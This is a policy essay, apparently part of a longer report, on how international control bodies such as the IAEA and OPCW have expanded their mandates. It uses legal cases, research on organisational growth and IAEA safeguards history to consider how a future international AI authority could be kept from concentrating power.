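# Mission creep in international control bodies, and how to keep an AI authority from concentrating power

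## What international control bodies do and what an AI authority would do

International control bodies are organisations, or standing groups of states, that monitor or restrict a dangerous technology. The best known is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that governments do not divert nuclear material from power stations and laboratories into weapons. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) does comparable work on poison gas and its ingredients. Since 2023, many politicians, scientists and company heads have wanted a similar AI authority, an international body with the power to monitor, license or halt AI development. As of December 2026, nobody has created one.

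Some critics think an AI authority would fail. Others fear that it would work and then grow into something its founders never intended, with a few states or officials using it to control everyone else. Older control bodies offer the best evidence on whether that happens, because they have had decades to change. Each began with a mandate, the tasks and powers that a founding treaty or decision gives it, and international law sets some limits on how far a body may stretch its mandate. Mission creep is growth in a body's tasks or powers that goes beyond its founding purpose or happens without fresh consent from those it binds. Politicisation means that members decide technical or legal questions by political alignment instead of evidence. Capture is control of a body's staff, information or decisions by one member or a small group for its own ends. Weakening is the loss of the access, money,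 votes or members that a body needs to do its job.

### Treaty bodies and supplier groups

The IAEA was founded in 1957. Its core task is nuclear safeguards, in which operators declare the nuclear material they hold and inspectors visit to check the declarations. It has 178 member states according to *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024), which compares five security agreements for lessons about AI. The OPCW, whose founders modelled it on the IAEA, implements the Chemical Weapons Convention, which came into force in 1997 and has 193 members. OPCW staff oversee the destruction of old stockpiles, carry out routine inspections and investigate alleged breaches through fact-finding missions.

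Supplier groups such as the Nuclear Suppliers Group and the Wassenaar Arrangement have no inspectors and are not based on a treaty. Several exporting governments set up the Nuclear Suppliers Group after India tested a nuclear device in 1974. The Wassenaar Arrangement has covered conventional arms and dual-use goods (goods with both civilian and military uses) since 1996. In each group, the members agree on lists of sensitive items and conditions for selling them, and each government applies the lists through its own export licences. Decisions need consensus, so a single member can block a change, and Wasil and colleagues mention accusations that Russia has blocked updates to the Wassenaar lists. The countries most affected often have no vote, and a buyer outside the group may find that every likely seller uses the same list.

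The Biological Weapons Convention relies on states to report on themselves rather than on inspectors or suppliers. While a party to it, the Soviet Union ran a secret weapons programme until defectors exposed it. Most proposals for an AI authority therefore start from the treaty bodies that have inspectors.

### Who decides, who pays and who punishes

The IAEA and the OPCW have similar structures. An assembly of all members (the General Conference at the IAEA, the Conference of the States Parties at the OPCW) approves budgets and sets general policy. A smaller governing board makes decisions between the assembly's sessions. The IAEA's Board of Governors has 35 members. Thirteen seats go to states with advanced nuclear technology, and the General Conference elects the other 22 members for two-year terms, taking regional balance into account. The OPCW's Executive Council has 41 members, all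 elected by the Conference. At both bodies, a director-general leads the secretariat, which is made up of permanent staff. The IAEA's director-general must win a two-thirds majority on the Board and then the approval of the General Conference, and then appoints many of the senior staff and oversees the recruitment of inspectors.

Members fund these bodies through annual contributions based roughly on the size of their economies, and many add voluntary money, often for a purpose they choose. The United States has long been the largest contributor to the IAEA, paying about a quarter of its regular budget. Supplier groups cost very little because national licensing offices do the work.

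The route from an inspector's finding to a penalty is long. Suppose an inspector finds less enriched uranium at a plant than the operator declared. The secretariat asks the state for an explanation and may take samples or inspect again. If the explanation is unsatisfactory, the director-general reports to the Board, which votes on whether the state has broken its obligations and can refer the case to the UN Security Council. The Council can impose sanctions or authorise military action, and any of its five permanent members can veto either step. Every government must then apply the sanctions under its own law and report back. An exiled opposition group revealed secret Iranian nuclear sites in 2002, and the Council imposed its first sanctions on Iran more than four years later, in December 2006. The OPCW's members can impose a milder penalty themselves, as they did when they suspended some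 of Syria's rights in the organisation over its use of chemical weapons.

Wasil and colleagues conclude that the IAEA has no authority to act directly and only supplies information to the UN Security Council and to member states. They are right that the agency inspects but does not punish, though its information has a little more influence than this suggests, because governments also cite its Board's findings to justify their own sanctions.

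### The functions of an AI authority, from weakest to strongest

People who call for an AI authority have very different things in mind. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), written by a group from universities and the AI companies Google DeepMind and OpenAI, lists eight functions that international bodies could perform. These functions, along with some later proposals, can be roughly ranked by how much power they would give such a body.

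Scientific advice is the least powerful function. A panel gathers the evidence on what AI systems can do and reports where experts agree, as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change does for the climate. The UN already has an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. Advice is not binding, but Ho and colleagues expected that even such a panel would have to resist politicisation.

The next function is setting common standards for testing, security and accident reporting, which governments then write into national law. These standards have little force unless ignoring them has consequences. In November 2026, the French president, Emmanuel Macron, argued that acceptance of the principles in the Paris Call for AI Security should be a condition for access to markets (allAfrica, *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework*, 2026).

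Verification means checking that companies and states keep to the standards. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, describes how this could be done remotely. An auditor sends cryptographic puzzles to randomly chosen chips in a data centre. A chip busy with an unreported training run will not answer in time. The auditor learns whether the chip is in use, but not what it is computing. Later, inspectors might visit data centres to check that nobody has tampered with the chips. Much of the technique is still immature. In the *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, scientists in the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between Chinese and Western researchers, asked for independent research on it, funded by many governments and philanthropists.

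Licensing goes further, because a developer must have permission before it starts. The requirement usually applies above a compute threshold, measured in the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. Belfield, writing in September 2024, saw 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP emerging as the common figure; the EU's AI Act uses 10<sup>25</sup>. A company planning a larger run would submit a case that the run was acceptably safe, and regulators would have to approve it, as they do with rocket launches and some high-risk biological experiments. Under this plan, national regulators would give the approval and an international agency would check the regulators. The agency would still have strong leverage under the Secure Chips Agreement that Belfield also proposes, which would bar states without the agency's certificate from importing the most advanced chips. For a country that makes no such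 chips, the certificate would amount to a licence for its whole frontier AI industry.

Some proposals would give an AI authority the power to halt work already under way. Belfield proposes halting training runs that break the rules and sanctioning the laboratories and data centres at fault. ControlAI, a campaign group, wants a regulator that can order AI models or applications to be shut down. A draft treaty by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group in California, would ban all training above a compute threshold.

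The strongest form of control is ownership, where the body builds the most advanced systems itself. In 1946 the United States proposed a similar arrangement for nuclear energy, an Atomic Development Authority that would own or manage the dangerous parts of the industry, but the plan failed amid disagreement with the Soviet Union. Ho and colleagues describe a milder version for AI, a public-private partnership that would spread access to advanced systems and perhaps develop some of them. Belfield proposes starting with a partnership between the United States, its allies and companies, merging the remaining projects into it, and only then seeking agreements with adversaries.

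Neither the IAEA nor the OPCW has moved far beyond verification. National regulators license reactors and close chemical plants, and the only notable thing the IAEA owns is a reserve of low-enriched uranium fuel. The history of the two bodies is therefore direct evidence about powers up to and including verification. There is much less evidence about licensing, halting and ownership, the powers that worry critics most.

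### Why the IAEA is the usual model

In mid-2023 Pope Francis, UN Secretary-General António Guterres, and several academics and companies took up the idea of an IAEA for AI. Part of the appeal is that the IAEA both shares nuclear technology and guards against its military use. Its statute requires it to "accelerate and enlarge the contribution of atomic energy to peace, health and prosperity" and to ensure, as far as it can, that its help serves no military purpose. States without a nuclear industry therefore had something to gain from joining. Belfield wants an AI agency to have the same two tasks, helping countries that accept inspection with skills and computing power. He also likes how the IAEA grew. Its first nuclear safeguards, in the late 1950s and early 1960s, covered only research reactors and small power reactors, and he expects an AI agency's duties to evolve step by step too.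 People who worry about mission creep will see that gradual expansion as a risk.

Some of the differences between uranium and AI make AI easier to control. Belfield points out that each dual-use good on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in the supply of AI chips depend on one to three companies. Training frontier models is also hard to hide. He thought a training run in 2030 might need tens of millions of chips and five gigawatts of power, as much as the largest nuclear power stations produce, so regulators would need to watch only five to ten very large companies.

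A trained AI model is a file that thieves can easily copy, and inspectors cannot account for every copy. Enriched uranium is easier to control because each kilogram takes a plant and time to make. Belfield accepts this difference and would instead control the training run, which he compares to the centrifuges that enrich uranium.

Compute thresholds also become outdated in a way that nuclear limits do not. The IAEA has for decades treated 25 kilograms of uranium-235, in highly enriched form, as roughly the amount from which a state could make a bomb, and the physics behind that figure will not change. By contrast, the cost of training a model to a given level of performance falls about tenfold every two years, according to estimates that Ho and colleagues cite. A model that costs $100 million to train today would cost about $1 million in four years. To keep a given capability under control,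 an authority would have to lower its threshold repeatedly, and so regulate more and more developers. The technology would create this pressure to expand, whatever the staff's ambitions. Belfield concedes that the case for his institutions would be much weaker if better algorithms, or training spread over many sites, ended the dependence on giant data centres.

AI inspectors would also have to inspect private companies with valuable secrets. Concerns about proprietary information have blocked verification before, when the United States rejected a method for checking compliance with the Biological Weapons Convention. In 1957, governments agreed on what a nuclear weapon could do. Belfield argued in 2024 that the main states also agreed to a remarkable degree on the dangers of frontier AI, and that testing would supply any missing evidence. The claim about agreement looks weaker after the diplomacy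 of 2026.

### Where the diplomacy stands in December 2026

On 23 November 2026 Guterres closed a summit on AI safety in Bridgetown, Barbados, by asking states to "develop within the next year" a multilateral framework for AI risk management with independent and credible oversight. That wording comes from an Al Jazeera report carried by Dominican Republic Post, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight* (2026). The UN's own news service, carried by allAfrica, reported that he asked states only to "begin discussions". He repeated the call to the Security Council the next day, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026), but he leaves office at the end of December. The framework he outlined includes shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, transparency requirements and independent evaluation of advanced models, which goes no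 further than verification on the ladder above. The boldest request in Bridgetown came from the prime minister of Barbados, Mia Mottley, who wants any national government that buys access to a frontier model to be able to cut it off in an emergency.

On 22 September, leaders and ministers from 21 countries and the European Commission went a little further, asking UN members to consider a new international body that would set standards, verify compliance and convene states when AI capabilities crossed agreed thresholds. The countries included Germany, Canada, Australia and Singapore. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) notes that the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India did not sign, so the statement lacked the support of the two leading AI powers.

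China is setting up its own international AI organisation. In July, 29 countries, including Russia and Brazil, signed an agreement to establish a World AI Cooperation Organisation, according to AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026). It will be based in Shanghai. By November it had 38 founding members, and China had become the first of them to approve the agreement, EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* reported. Its announced work is to form partnerships and help poorer countries build AI capacity, which does not make it an AI authority. The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) described Beijing as not opposed to oversight within the UN.

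The IAEA's director-general, Rafael Grossi, has himself expressed doubts. RIA Novosti ran a July interview with him under the headline *Гросси выступил против глобального контроля над искусственным интеллектом* (2026), or "Grossi comes out against global control of artificial intelligence", but his words were milder. He said he was no great supporter of what some people call AI governance, because nobody can grasp what is going on in Russia, China and the United States all at once and then pretend to be managing it. He did want some common criteria, and he wanted to work with the leading companies to secure minimum guarantees, much as the IAEA works with the Russian nuclear company Rosatom.

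President Donald Trump told the General Assembly on 22 September that the United States totally rejects any attempt to "construct a globalist scheme" to control AI, according to Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026). His science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had already rejected centralised control of AI at the Security Council in September 2025. Kratsios took much the same position there in the week of Trump's speech and added that nobody should allow international dialogue to drift into global governance, according to Anadolu Ajansı's *ABD'li yetkili, "süper yapay zekaya" yönelik küresel kontrol mekanizmasına karşı olduklarını belirtti*. He fears mission creep in talks that have not yet produced a body with any powers.

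## Mandate expansion and mission creep

The phrase "mission creep" comes from the military intervention in Somalia. In December 1992 American troops landed there to protect food deliveries during a famine. The UN force that took over in May 1993 had orders to disarm the warring factions and help rebuild the state, and by June its soldiers were hunting a faction leader. Jim Hoagland, a columnist at *The Washington Post*, warned of "mission creep" that year, and the phrase caught on after 18 American soldiers died in a battle in Mogadishu in October. People now apply it to almost any organisation that has taken on work they dislike.

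The Security Council voted for the wider operation in Somalia in March 1993, so the soldiers there were following orders. Mandate expansion is the neutral term for any growth in a body's tasks or powers, whether or not its members agreed to it. It counts as mission creep only if it strays from the founding purpose or lacks fresh consent. A small change that officials make quietly can therefore be mission creep, even though much larger growth may not be.

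### Three questions to ask about a new task

The first question is who authorised the task. A new treaty gives the strongest authority, because it binds only the states that ratify it. A consensus decision is weaker, a majority vote over some members' objections is weaker still, and an instruction from the secretariat alone is the weakest. The second question is whether the task serves the purpose the founders wrote down. The third is whether a member can decline it without losing anything it already had, such as access to technology or good standing under the original treaty.

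The tsunami service of the nuclear-test-ban organisation in Vienna is at most a harmless case of mission creep. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 has not come into force, but a preparatory commission already runs its network of some 300 stations, which detect explosions through the ground, the oceans and the air. The same instruments pick up earthquakes under the sea. After the Indian Ocean tsunami of December 2004 killed more than 200,000 people, the commission's member states agreed to share the data with warning centres, at first as a trial and from 2006 as a regular service. Each national centre that wants the data signs its own agreement, and no country has to take it. The service could be called mission creep only because the treaty exists to stop nuclear tests, although its text protects the exchange of data for science. The stations still record what they always recorded,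 and the commission gains no new power over any state.

Suppose a director-general told chemical weapons inspectors to look for signs of forced labour during factory visits and report them to the UN's human rights officials. No member voted for this task, and it falls outside the founders' purpose of ridding the world of chemical weapons, even though the cause is good and the inspectors are already on site. States could not refuse it, because turning the inspectors away would breach the weapons treaty. Governments with forced labour to hide would have a new reason to delay visas, restrict routes through the plant and dispute each visit, which would hinder the weapons inspections.

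A majority vote would supply the missing authority but leave the other two problems unsolved. A separate agreement that states could choose whether to sign would supply the authority and also solve the problem of consent. The Additional Protocol is an agreement of this kind, and it gives IAEA inspectors wider access in the states that accept it. The OPCW's members used a majority vote in 2018 to let the secretariat identify the users of chemical weapons, over the objections of some members.

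The most important safeguard against an international body concentrating power is its members' ability to refuse each new task. A body whose members can refuse may waste money or lose focus, but it will struggle to dominate anyone. Members must be able to refuse in practice, though. Under the Secure Chips Agreement that Belfield proposes, a country could formally reject a new condition for its certificate and then find no one willing to sell it advanced chips.

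### What the law permits

An international body has only the powers its members gave it, called conferred powers, whereas a state may do anything that international law does not forbid. A body that exceeds its powers acts *ultra vires*. No treaty can list every power a body will need, so lawyers also accept implied powers, which the body must have to do its job but which its founders never mentioned. Most legal argument about mission creep is about how freely to imply such powers.

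The leading case on implied powers is the International Court of Justice's *Reparation for Injuries Suffered in the Service of the United Nations* (1949). In September 1948 gunmen in Jerusalem killed Count Folke Bernadotte, the UN's mediator, and the General Assembly asked whether the UN itself could claim compensation from a state responsible for such a death. The UN Charter did not cover the point. The judges agreed unanimously that the UN could claim for its own losses and decided by 11 votes to 4 that it could also claim for those of the victim or the victim's family. They reasoned that the UN had rights and duties separate from those of its members, and that the people it had to send into dangerous places could work properly only if the UN could protect them. The power to bring claims was therefore a necessary implication of the Charter, though the judges added that this did not make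 the UN a "super-state".

Judge Green Hackworth wrote an important dissent from the Court's test, as Arsanjani explains in *Are there Limits to the Dynamic Interpretation of the Constitution and Statutes* (2019), a report for the Institute of International Law. Hackworth accepted that the UN could claim for its own losses, but argued that an implied power must flow from a power the founders had expressly granted and be necessary for using it. The majority had started from the UN's duties as a whole. That difference matters because duties in a founding treaty are usually broad, and the more broadly a lawyer describes them, the more powers seem necessary to carry them out.

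In 1962 the International Court of Justice read the UN's powers still more broadly. The Soviet Union, France and several other members were refusing to pay for UN forces in the Middle East and the Congo. One argument was that the Charter left peace and security to the Security Council, so the General Assembly could not bill members for such operations. In *Certain Expenses of the United Nations*, the judges rejected this by nine votes to five. They said the Council's responsibility was "primary" and only enforcement action belonged to it alone. They also set a general presumption that an action is within the UN's powers if it is appropriate for one of the UN's stated purposes. Since the Charter had no procedure for testing whether such acts were valid, each organ had to judge its own jurisdiction, at least at first. The judges added that even an act by the wrong organ could leave the UN owing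 money.

The ruling required whoever objects to a UN action to show that it exceeds the organization's powers, which is hard because the UN's purposes are so broad. The Soviet Union and France still refused to pay, and in 1965 the United States gave up its campaign to take away their votes over the arrears.

The judges were much stricter with the World Health Organization (WHO). In 1993 its assembly voted to ask them whether using nuclear weapons would break international law, including the WHO's own constitution. The WHO's legal counsel had warned that the question was probably outside its mandate. The United States proposed declaring it outside the mandate, but lost the vote 62 to 38. In *Legality of the Use by a State of Nuclear Weapons* (1996), the judges voted 11 to 3 not to answer. They accepted that the WHO could deal with the health effects of nuclear weapons and help countries prepare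 for them. But they reasoned that those effects would be the same whether the attack was legal or illegal, so the WHO did not need the answer to do its work.

The judges based this ruling on the principle of speciality, meaning that a body's powers extend only as far as the common interests its members entrusted to it. An implied power had to be a necessary implication of those purposes, and the use of force was a matter for the UN itself. Arsanjani notes that the judges also held that a vote cannot give a body a power it lacks, even if the vote follows all the proper rules. Judge Christopher Weeramantry dissented, arguing that the WHO had every reason to ask because the world would turn to it for help after a nuclear attack. On the same day, the judges still answered a very similar question from the General Assembly, which may discuss anything within the scope of the UN Charter.

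The human rights instruction to weapons inspectors would probably fail the test that the WHO failed, because a factory's chemical accounts do not depend on how the state treats its workers. An AI authority's implied powers would depend on how its founders described its purpose. A duty to check declared training runs would allow few, whereas a duty to make sure that AI benefits humanity would allow almost as many as the UN has.

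### Growth by reinterpretation

Amending a founding treaty is slow, so members often change its meaning through practice instead. The 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties permits this when later practice establishes that the parties agree on the new reading. The Security Council veto is one example. The UN Charter requires the "concurring votes" of the five permanent members for important decisions, which on its face means that all five must vote in favour. Members have long let decisions pass when a permanent member abstains, and the International Court of Justice accepted this practice in 1971.

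The World Bank changed more. When governments founded it in 1944, their main concern was not the development of poor countries, but it now works on poverty, education, the environment and corruption. Aron Broches, its general counsel, wrote in 1959 that the Bank could use a power that nothing in its articles implied, as long as the power might further the Bank's purposes and the articles did not prohibit it. This test is far looser than the judges' requirement of necessity. Ervin Hexner, Broches's counterpart at the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to countries in financial trouble, wrote with approval of "bold interpretations, which transcend the intentions of the founding fathers", and added that the member states had expressly or tacitly approved them.

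Arsanjani concluded that some of these readings amount to informal amendments and that outside control over them is practically nonexistent or ineffective. A reading that members generally accept is authoritative even if some of them disagree. But Arsanjani found that organisations are more careful with provisions that specifically limit what they may do. The UN, for instance, could not curtail a state's membership rights by reinterpreting the Charter and would have to amend it. This suggests that an express prohibition in an AI authority's treaty would last better than a general statement of purpose.

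Open objection can also slow reinterpretation, as a recent case about strikes illustrates. The International Labour Organization (ILO), a UN agency in which governments, employers and workers all have votes, oversees a 1948 convention on trade unions that never mentions strikes. In 1952 one of its committees declared the right to strike an essential part of trade union rights. Other ILO committees gradually adopted the same view of the convention, while employers' representatives disputed it. The ILO referred the question to the International Court of Justice in November 2023. In May 2026 the judges decided by ten votes to four that the convention protects the right, according to UN Geneva's *Right to strike protected under key labour treaty, says UN World Court* (2026).

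In *Right to Strike under ILO Convention No. 87* (2026), the International Court of Justice concluded that the convention protects the right to strike, but its reasoning was more cautious than that result. The judges did not count statements by the ILO's supervisory committees as state practice in themselves. Most parties to the convention had accepted the committees' reading, but several had challenged it, which was enough to stop the judges from finding that the parties agreed. They relied on the convention's wording, since a strike can be one of the "activities" it lets unions organise, and gave the committees' statements "great weight" as confirmation. Officials and experts therefore cannot rewrite a treaty simply by repeating their view of it. But where the wording leaves room for interpretation, their view carries a good deal of weight, and a state that disagrees should object early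 and in public.

### Why judges rarely get the chance

Only states can sue or be sued in the International Court of Justice, so a government that thinks the IAEA has exceeded its mandate cannot take the agency there. The Court can give an advisory opinion, but only when an authorised body asks for one, and a majority that has just voted for a new task has little reason to ask. The opinion is not normally binding. In 1996 Judge Shigeru Oda counted only three earlier requests from specialised agencies, according to the Court's summary of the WHO case. Neither the IAEA nor the OPCW has ever requested an advisory opinion.

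Founders chose to let international organisations interpret their own mandates. Delegates at the 1945 San Francisco conference considered naming a final interpreter of the UN Charter and deliberately did not. The World Bank and the IMF leave the final interpretation of their articles to their internal boards. Arsanjani defends this choice up to a point, arguing that cooperation is voluntary and that outside review the members had not agreed to might paralyse an organisation or break it up.

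The Security Council's decisions are even harder to review. In 1992 Libya asked the Court to protect it from American and British pressure to hand over two men suspected of the Lockerbie airliner bombing. Three days after the hearings closed, the Council ordered Libya to surrender them and threatened sanctions. The judges voted 11 to 5 against giving Libya interim protection because the Council's decision appeared to override the treaty on which Libya relied. Judge Mohamed Shahabuddeen asked whether the Council's powers had any limits and who, apart from the Council, could say what they were. The Court has never settled these questions. If an AI authority referred cases to the Council, as the IAEA does, no court could be relied on to review what the Council decided.

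### Three explanations of why bodies grow

One explanation is ambitious staff. Officials want secure jobs, larger budgets and work that matters, and a new task offers all three. If staff drive expansion, new tasks should appear wherever a problem interests them and suits their training, whether or not any government has asked. The Graduate Institute's *How International Bureaucrats Shape Bioethics* describes a research project whose hypothesis is that entrepreneurial officials best explain how UNESCO (the UN's education and culture agency) and the WHO moved into the ethics of biology and medicine, by recruiting experts and winning over interested groups.

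Another explanation for mission creep is loose supervision. Governments delegate work to people who know more about it than they do, and cannot follow what those people do every day. Members who disagree with one another also find it hard to unite against an official who has gone too far. On this account, staff are much the same everywhere, but members watch them more closely in some bodies than in others. Mandates should therefore expand most in bodies whose boards seldom meet, whose members have few vetoes, or whose income does not depend on a few governments.

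Pressure to expand may instead come from the strongest member state. A body depends on that state for money, attention and political cover. If so, new tasks should follow its priorities and shrink when a new government there loses interest. This explanation is the most troubling one for an AI authority, because a stronger governing board is a sensible remedy for ambitious or unsupervised officials but helps much less if the board's most powerful state is driving the expansion.

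### What the job advertisements reveal

*The Scope Expansion of International Organizations* (2026), by Qi Liu, a doctoral candidate at Harvard, is the largest test of these ideas. Liu collected 630,500 job advertisements that 234 international organisations posted between 2007 and 2024. Unlike a founding treaty, which sets out an organisation's purpose, the advertisements describe the daily work of its staff. Liu read and labelled 3,106 of them by hand, then trained a language model to sort the rest into 27 subjects. A job that covers agriculture, trade and development counts as a third of a job in each. Liu then averaged the jobs each organisation advertised in a quarter to calculate the share of its work that went to each subject.

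Liu then looked at what happened when a subject suddenly became urgent, as AI did when ChatGPT was released in November 2022. Using a method called difference-in-differences, Liu compared the change in organisations that the event might affect with the change over the same period in organisations far from the subject, such as the UN's HIV/AIDS programme. Liu treated the largest economy among each organisation's members as its strongest member and used that country's speeches at the UN General Assembly to judge whether it had made the subject a priority.

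Where the strongest member had given AI more attention, the share of work on AI and telecommunications rose by about 23.7 percentage points compared with the control group, but it did not rise detectably elsewhere. Climate work followed the same pattern around the negotiations for the 2015 Paris Agreement. Its share grew by 27.5 percentage points where the strongest member cared more about the climate. Liu estimates this at about 121 extra staff for each of 43 organisations. After Donald Trump won the American election of November 2016, US-led development organisations cut the climate share of their new jobs by about 26 percentage points within a year. Across all US-led organisations, the fall was about 9 points, too small to distinguish from chance.

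Senior officials seem to have made these changes because they anticipated what the strongest member wanted, not because it ordered and paid for them. In Liu's analysis of 342,812 records of earmarked government contributions, more climate money in one year did not predict more climate work in the next. Interviews with 14 staff members, who had worked in 11 organisations between them, suggested that senior officials guess what the strongest member will want and act before it asks. At the Caribbean Development Bank, according to one former official, many members and staff wanted more work with private business. Canada was not interested and the idea made no progress, while work on gender, a Canadian priority, grew.

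An organisation's officials can misjudge what a powerful state wants or go further than it will accept. In 2023 a senior US Treasury official, Jay Shambaugh, told the IMF that it should not try to be an expert on the climate, although the Biden administration supported climate cooperation. In 2025 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent complained that climate, gender and social policy were crowding out the IMF's core work. Liu treats such complaints as marking the limit of what a powerful state will tolerate. The pattern combines staff ambition with the strongest member's influence, and Liu found the AI effect stronger where power among an organisation's leading members was concentrated in one state. The study is a weaker test of whether loose supervision matters, because Liu did not compare voting rules and left differences in staff discretion to later research.

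The effect sizes deserve some caution, because AI alone took up less than 0.2 per cent of the average job even at the end of the period, so nearly all of the 23.7 points must be telecommunications work. Liu also made some judgement calls, such as classing the United States, China and Indonesia as states that had not made international AI governance a priority, although all three mentioned AI in their speeches. The European Banking Authority, one example of an expanding organisation, may have grown for a simpler reason. In January 2023, weeks after ChatGPT appeared, an EU law came into force that gave the authority new duties to oversee banks' technology suppliers.

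The measure has a more basic limit for control bodies, because job advertisements can show that an organisation has hired climate economists but not whether its inspectors have gained the right to enter more buildings, or whether a state could refuse them. Liu's 27 subjects also do not include weapons inspection. Liu reports that only about 60 per cent of the IAEA's work concerns energy, which Liu treats as its core mandate, and that the rest goes to subjects such as health, the environment and agriculture. That is not evidence of mission creep, because sharing nuclear technology was part of the IAEA's founding purpose.

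### Who designs new bodies, and how old ones grew

In *Organizational Progeny* (2014), the political scientist Tana Johnson argued that officials from existing organisations often help to design new ones and use the chance to protect the new bodies from governments. Using statistics on a large sample of organisations along with case histories, Johnson found that bodies designed with such officials tended to have fewer of the controls that governments normally rely on, such as vetoes and a tight hold on the budget. This supports explaining mission creep by a mixture of ambitious staff and loose supervision, with the staff arranging the supervision themselves. If UN officials draft the framework that Guterres asked for in Bridgetown, governments would do well to check which controls it lacks.

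Cause and effect are hard to establish from comparisons of this kind. Governments may invite officials to help mainly when they care little about a subject, or when they already want a body that can work without interference. In either case, the controls would have been weak even without the officials' help. Weak controls also make it easier for a body to outgrow its mandate, but they do not prove that it did.

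In *To Reform the World* (2017), the legal historian Guy Fiti Sinclair follows three organisations over decades: the ILO between the world wars, the UN as it developed peacekeeping, and the World Bank. Each gained powers with little formal amendment, mostly through memos, legal opinions and new routines. Sinclair gives more weight to ideas than the other three explanations do. Officials and their lawyers believed they were helping to build modern states on a Western model, and they saw each new power as a natural part of that work. The World Bank's articles forbid it to let politics influence its decisions, but its lawyers reasoned that corruption and bad government were economic problems and so within its purpose.

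Histories like these can record who wrote the crucial opinion, what the argument was and who objected, details that a table of job advertisements leaves out. But they cannot show how common such growth is, because Sinclair chose three organisations that had expanded a great deal. Organisations that stayed within their mandates would have been less interesting to write about.

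## How the IAEA's inspection powers grew

The IAEA's Statute, which 81 countries approved in 1956, gave inspectors strong powers but few places to use them. It allows them to enter any relevant place at any time, see the records and question the people who handle the nuclear material. But these powers apply only to projects that the agency supports and to cases where governments ask for nuclear safeguards.

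The founders also expected the agency to become the centre of the world's nuclear trade. But exporters preferred to deal directly with their customers and used the agency to check that buyers kept to peaceful uses, according to *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of the Safeguards System* (1995), an IAEA report to its General Conference. In 1959 Japan became the first state to ask for such checks, on uranium from Canada. Each early agreement covered a particular shipment or reactor, so a buyer could build a second plant with its own resources without telling anyone. These first safeguards easily pass the three questions about authority, purpose and refusal, although a buyer that refused inspection might have had to find another seller.

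The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which came into force in 1970, extended nuclear safeguards from single items to whole countries. Every party except the five recognised nuclear powers must accept safeguards on all its nuclear material in peaceful use, whether imported or produced domestically. A committee open to all IAEA members negotiated the model for these comprehensive agreements in 1970 and 1971. Comprehensive safeguards were the largest expansion of the agency's mandate, and they had the strongest kind of authority, because each state ratified the NPT and then concluded its own agreement with the IAEA. States could also refuse to join the NPT, as India, Israel and Pakistan have, and the agency still inspects only particular items in those countries.

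### What inspectors missed in Iraq

The negotiators of the comprehensive agreements kept routine inspections narrow. The delegations of Euratom, the European nuclear energy community, insisted that inspectors go only to "strategic points" agreed in advance, in places the state had declared. If the agency suspected that a declaration was incomplete, it could ask for a special inspection elsewhere, but it almost never did. Laura Rockwood, who worked in the agency's legal office from 1985 to 2013, writes in *The IAEA's State-Level Concept and the Law of Unintended Consequences* that for the first 20 years inspectors concentrated on declared material, one plant at a time. They looked for secret production inside declared plants, especially research reactors, but not elsewhere in the country.

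Iraq had a comprehensive agreement, and inspectors regularly visited its research centre at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, to check the reactor fuel, which was always in order. Meanwhile, Iraqi scientists were working on uranium enrichment in nearby buildings that the inspectors had no routine right to enter. After Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991, the UN Security Council ordered it to give up any nuclear weapons work and let the agency search the whole country, with help from the UN commission that disarmed Iraq of its other weapons. In June inspectors photographed a convoy of lorries carrying away enrichment equipment, and Iraqi soldiers fired over their heads. In July Iraq admitted that it had tried three methods of enrichment. Years later its officials admitted that, after invading Kuwait in 1990, they had begun a crash programme to make a bomb from the reactor fuel the inspectors had been checking.

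### Did the agency already have the power to search?

The Board of Governors responded by telling the agency to check the completeness of declarations as well as their correctness. A declaration is correct if the listed material is where the state says it is, and complete if nothing is missing from the list. The Board asked for both checks in South Africa in September 1991 and reaffirmed in February 1992 that the agency had the right to ensure that safeguards covered all peaceful nuclear material in any state with a comprehensive agreement. A year later inspectors found an anomaly in North Korea's first declaration, and the Board called access to more places there "essential and urgent". North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the NPT.

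The Board made these decisions without any state signing a new agreement. If the power to look for undeclared material was new, the decisions were mission creep, because they bound states that had not agreed to it and could not decline. If the power had been in the agreements since 1971, the agency was only starting to use it.

Rockwood argues that the agency always had the power to look beyond the material a state had reported. The model agreement gives the agency "the right and the obligation" to ensure that nuclear safeguards cover all nuclear material in peaceful use, and the drafters rejected a proposal to limit inspectors to reported material. Inspectors had therefore kept to that limit out of habit. Hans Blix, the director-general at the time, compared this to looking for a lost key under a street lamp because the light was better there.

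Law professor Dan Joyner replied in *A Response to Laura Rockwood* (Arms Control Law, 2014) that the Board cannot settle the meaning of a comprehensive agreement for both sides, because each one is a treaty between the agency and one state. He added that the clause Rockwood relies on applies only "in accordance with the terms of this Agreement", and that apart from special inspections those terms contain no procedure for finding undeclared material. He also quoted Mohamed ElBaradei, who ran the agency's legal office from 1984 to 1993 and later led the agency, as writing that for decades the NPT's members had expected the IAEA only to verify what they declared.

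The drafting record favours Rockwood, because governments that rejected a clause confining inspectors to reported material can hardly have meant to impose that limit. Joyner goes too far in warning that Rockwood's reading would let inspectors demand entry anywhere, since Rockwood accepts that the agreements contain few tools for such a search. But Joyner is right that the thirty-five governments on the Board cannot rewrite other states' treaties, however sensible the new reading. Wider acceptance has since strengthened that reading. In 2024 the IAEA General Conference, where every member has a vote, passed a resolution noting that the comprehensive agreements should provide for checks of both correctness and completeness.

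### Dividing the reform in two

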